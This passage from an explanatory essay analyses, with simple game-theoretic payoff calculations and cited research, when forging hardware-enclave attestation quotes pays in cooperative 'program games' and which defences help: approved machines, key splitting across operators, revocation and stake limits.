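Critics reply that many people buy the technology because they don't trust whoever has the machine. HD Moore, a security researcher quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), is surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks. He says the research should change the minds of customers who expected privacy in untrusted data centres. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that accept any machine with a valid quote, wherever it is. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that even in a guarded data centre, a technician, a supplier or a government with a court order could get the brief access an attack needs.

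The critics and the manufacturers disagree less about the hardware than about what people should use it for. In a program game, the critics' point is decisive whenever Alice hosts her own enclave, because she profits from a false quote and can open the case whenever she likes without anyone noticing. The manufacturers' assumption fits a game in which she rents a machine from a company with no interest in the outcome.

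### When forging pays

Suppose Bob runs the clique program. Alice gets 3 by running it too, or 5 by forging its quote and defecting. If forging costs her $c$ per interaction, it pays when

$$5 - c > 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c < 2.$$

If forging is free, she has an undetectable deviation, and mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome left.

Bob usually doesn't know what forging would cost his counterpart. Suppose a share $s$ of the valid clique quotes he receives are forged, and everyone who forges one defects. By running the clique program he averages $3(1-s)$. By submitting "always defect" he gets 1, because honest clique programs punish him and forgers defect anyway. The clique program is therefore better as long as

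$$3(1-s) > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

So Bob should keep cooperating even if half of the quotes are forged, which would leave him with an average payoff of 1.5. That is a surprisingly high rate of forgery to tolerate, but the comparison covers only two of his options, and he has a third if he can forge quotes too.

Suppose all players can forge at the same cost $c$. When a share $s$ of them do so and the rest run the clique program honestly, a forger averages $5(1-s) + s - c$, since two forgers who meet both defect. This equals the honest average of $3(1-s)$ when

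$$s = 2 - c.$$

At that point forging stops being worthwhile for anyone else, because too few honest players are left to exploit. Every player's average payoff is then $3(c-1)$.

| Cost of forging | Share of clique quotes that are forged | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1.75 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1.33 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Less than 1.33 | 67% | 1.00 |

In the last row, some players defect openly instead of trying to cooperate, and more do so as the cost of forging falls. The players therefore lose the whole benefit of attestation once the cost falls to four thirds, well before forging is free. The table assumes everyone is able and willing to forge. If only a tenth of the players are, honest players average at least 2.70.

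### Larger losses

The two-thirds threshold depends on Bob losing little when Alice exploits him. He gets 0 instead of 1, which is only slightly worse than mutual defection. Suppose instead that he loses $L$ and ends up with $-L$, perhaps because his enclave gives hers access to his savings or his customers' data. The clique program is now better than "always defect" only if

$$3(1-s) - Ls > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s < \frac{2}{3+L}.$$

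The limit is 20% when $L = 7$, 2% when $L = 97$, and 0.2% when $L = 997$. A player with a lot to lose should therefore not rely on a quote, even if forgery is rare.

Bob's potential loss may also affect Alice's incentive to forge. If she receives whatever Bob loses, she gets $5 + L$ by exploiting him, so she benefits from forging if it costs her less than $2 + L$. A larger $L$ therefore makes forgery more attractive to her, and it also lowers the rate of forgery that Bob can tolerate.

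### One key, many interactions

Alice pays for an attack once but can use it repeatedly. If it costs $A$ and she uses it in $N$ interactions, the cost per interaction is $A/N$. Suppose a payoff of 1 is worth a dollar and forging gains her \$2 in each Prisoner's Dilemma. Equipment that costs \$1,000 is then a poor investment for a single interaction, but she breaks even after 500. The parts in *DDRop* cost \$159, which she would recover within 80 interactions.

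An extracted signing key is especially valuable because Alice can use it on any computer, give copies to friends, or sell forged quotes to people who have never opened a server. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this danger with a bot that, as Intel confirmed on its community forum, issued fake attestations signed with a genuine SGX key. Someone with access to a service like this pays only what it charges for a forgery, which could be close to nothing. With *DDRop* or Mior, the false measurements come from a compromised machine, so an attacker who wants to supply many others has to keep servers running for them.

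The price of the equipment is therefore a poor guide to the security of a large market. The players also need to know how many people could share one successful attack and how long it would keep working.

### Machines in known places

If Alice's enclave has to run in a data centre she doesn't control, she can't easily attach a circuit board to it. Chuang and colleagues report that enclave projects have been moving towards this requirement since their disclosure. Some check that a machine belongs to a known cloud provider. A stricter check accepts only individual processors on an approved list, so a key from a processor Alice bought second-hand is useless.

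WireTap's developers similarly advised networks not to let arbitrary parties join as trusted members. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* presents this as an argument against open networks of enclaves altogether. Two strangers can still play a program game under such rules, but each needs a machine that someone else has approved, and both must trust whoever keeps the list of approved machines.

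Ordinary attestation can't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a quote to a connection, and none prevented the diversion, because the protocol checks a server's software but not its location. The flaw affected products including the WhatsApp service discussed earlier. It seriously limits the protection channel binding offers, since one compromised machine can endanger players who thought they were talking to a sound one. If Bob knows which processor Alice should be using, he can reduce this risk by accepting quotes only from that processor.

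Proof of location also doesn't protect against the data centre's own staff, who have physical access, and the operator controls the hypervisor and firmware that Mior requires. Alice then has to bribe someone instead of buying equipment, which probably costs more and is more likely to be discovered. But if Alice is herself a large cloud company, Bob learns very little from proof that her enclave runs in her own data centre.

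### Several operators and several makes

The players can make bribery harder by splitting the key that signs Alice's move among enclaves at several companies, much as Stephenson and colleagues split an inventor's secret. Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEEBFT*, work out when the companies would profit from colluding. They assume that anyone with physical access to an enclave can break it, so the security in their model comes entirely from what the companies stand to lose.

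Suppose $K$ companies must cooperate to steal a prize $\omega$, which they would share equally. They get caught with probability $p$, in which case they lose the prize and each suffers a loss of $F$. Collusion can be an equilibrium only if

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\omega}{K} \geq pF.$$

Even then, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody colludes, because a company that approaches the others alone risks exposure and gains nothing. If the companies differ, the conspirators will choose the ones with the least to lose, so adding a small company can weaken the group.

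Thieves may not be able to take everything at once. If they can take only a fraction $\beta$ of the total value $V$ before someone notices, collusion doesn't pay as long as $V$ is below

$$V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{K p F}{(1-p)\beta}.$$

Shamis and colleagues set $K = 3$, $p = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.06$ and $F$ at \$135 billion, or 7.5% of the market value of a very large technology company. The result is about \$1.19 trillion.

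This estimate uses generous inputs. The 15% comes from research on how often authorities catch a price-fixing cartel in a year, but the model defines $p$ as the chance of detection while the theft is under way, and $\beta$ corresponds to roughly a month of stock market trading. Scaled down to a month, $p$ is about 1.3% and the safe value is about \$92 billion. The 15% is defensible if the companies also expect punishment for a theft discovered months later, and Shamis and colleagues argue that physical traces could make detection more likely than it is for a cartel.

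The assumption about $\beta$ matters more for a program game. If the enclaves control a payment key, the thieves can empty the account in one transaction, so $\beta$ is 1. With three conspirators and a 15% chance of detection, the safe value is about $0.53F$. For giant companies that is still \$71 billion, far more than most games would involve. But if the operators are hobbyists who would each lose \$10,000, the safe value is about \$5,300. The model also doesn't cover a government that orders several companies to cooperate, since a company that obeys a legal order may face no penalty.

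Using several makes of processor protects against a different risk, a flaw in a single make. Shamis and colleagues point out that if the operators use different hardware, an attacker needs flaws in different makes that are exploitable at the same time. This works well against a flaw like Mior, which affects only AMD, but less well against interposers, because Intel and AMD chose similar kinds of memory encryption and *TEE.fail* succeeded against both. If Alice owns all the machines, requiring a second make only means that she has to pay for a second attack.

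*Crossroads* (Austgen, Vilardell and Juels, 2026) responds to the attacks by making enclaves an optional extra layer. It describes a system for moving assets between blockchains that divides its keys among a committee, and its proof of security requires only that enough members are honest. The system can also use signatures that reveal which members misbehaved and a council that can freeze funds. In a program game, a design like this would protect the players' money even after someone forges a quote, but the players would be relying on the committee more than on attestation.

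### Revocation and limits on the stakes

Once a manufacturer learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate. Intel did this after the *TEE.fail* bot appeared. It also warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot used an old copy of the revocation list and would still accept the forged quotes. So Bob's program has to fetch a current list before it relies on a quote.

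Revocation raises the cost of each forgery by limiting how often Alice can use a key. If she paid \$1,000 for the key and Intel revokes it after 100 interactions, each forgery has cost her \$10. But Intel must first discover the theft. The researchers announced what they had done, whereas a thief would keep quiet and might defect only occasionally, so that each victim blames something else. Revocation also doesn't fix the underlying weakness, so Alice can attack another processor with the same equipment. Revoking every vulnerable model would exclude most servers now on sale.

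The players can also keep the stakes so low that forging isn't worthwhile. If an attack costs $A$ dollars and works in $N$ interactions before revocation, a payoff of 1 must be worth less than $A/(2N)$ dollars. For a \$1,000 attack, the limit is \$500 if Alice can use it once, but only \$5 if she can use it 100 times. Dividing a large deal into small ones therefore doesn't help if Alice uses the same key for all of them. The limit has to apply to the total she could take before the others stop trusting the key.

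Shamis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about large systems, where what matters is how much a thief can extract during the break-in, not the total value the system protects. They recommend restarting enclaves often and keeping little information in them. This limits how long a secret stolen from an enclave's memory stays useful, but it doesn't stop someone who has the processor's signing key, because she can forge a new quote after every restart. A deposit held by a contract on a public ledger is more useful against her, if the contract can itself check whether she made the promised payment.
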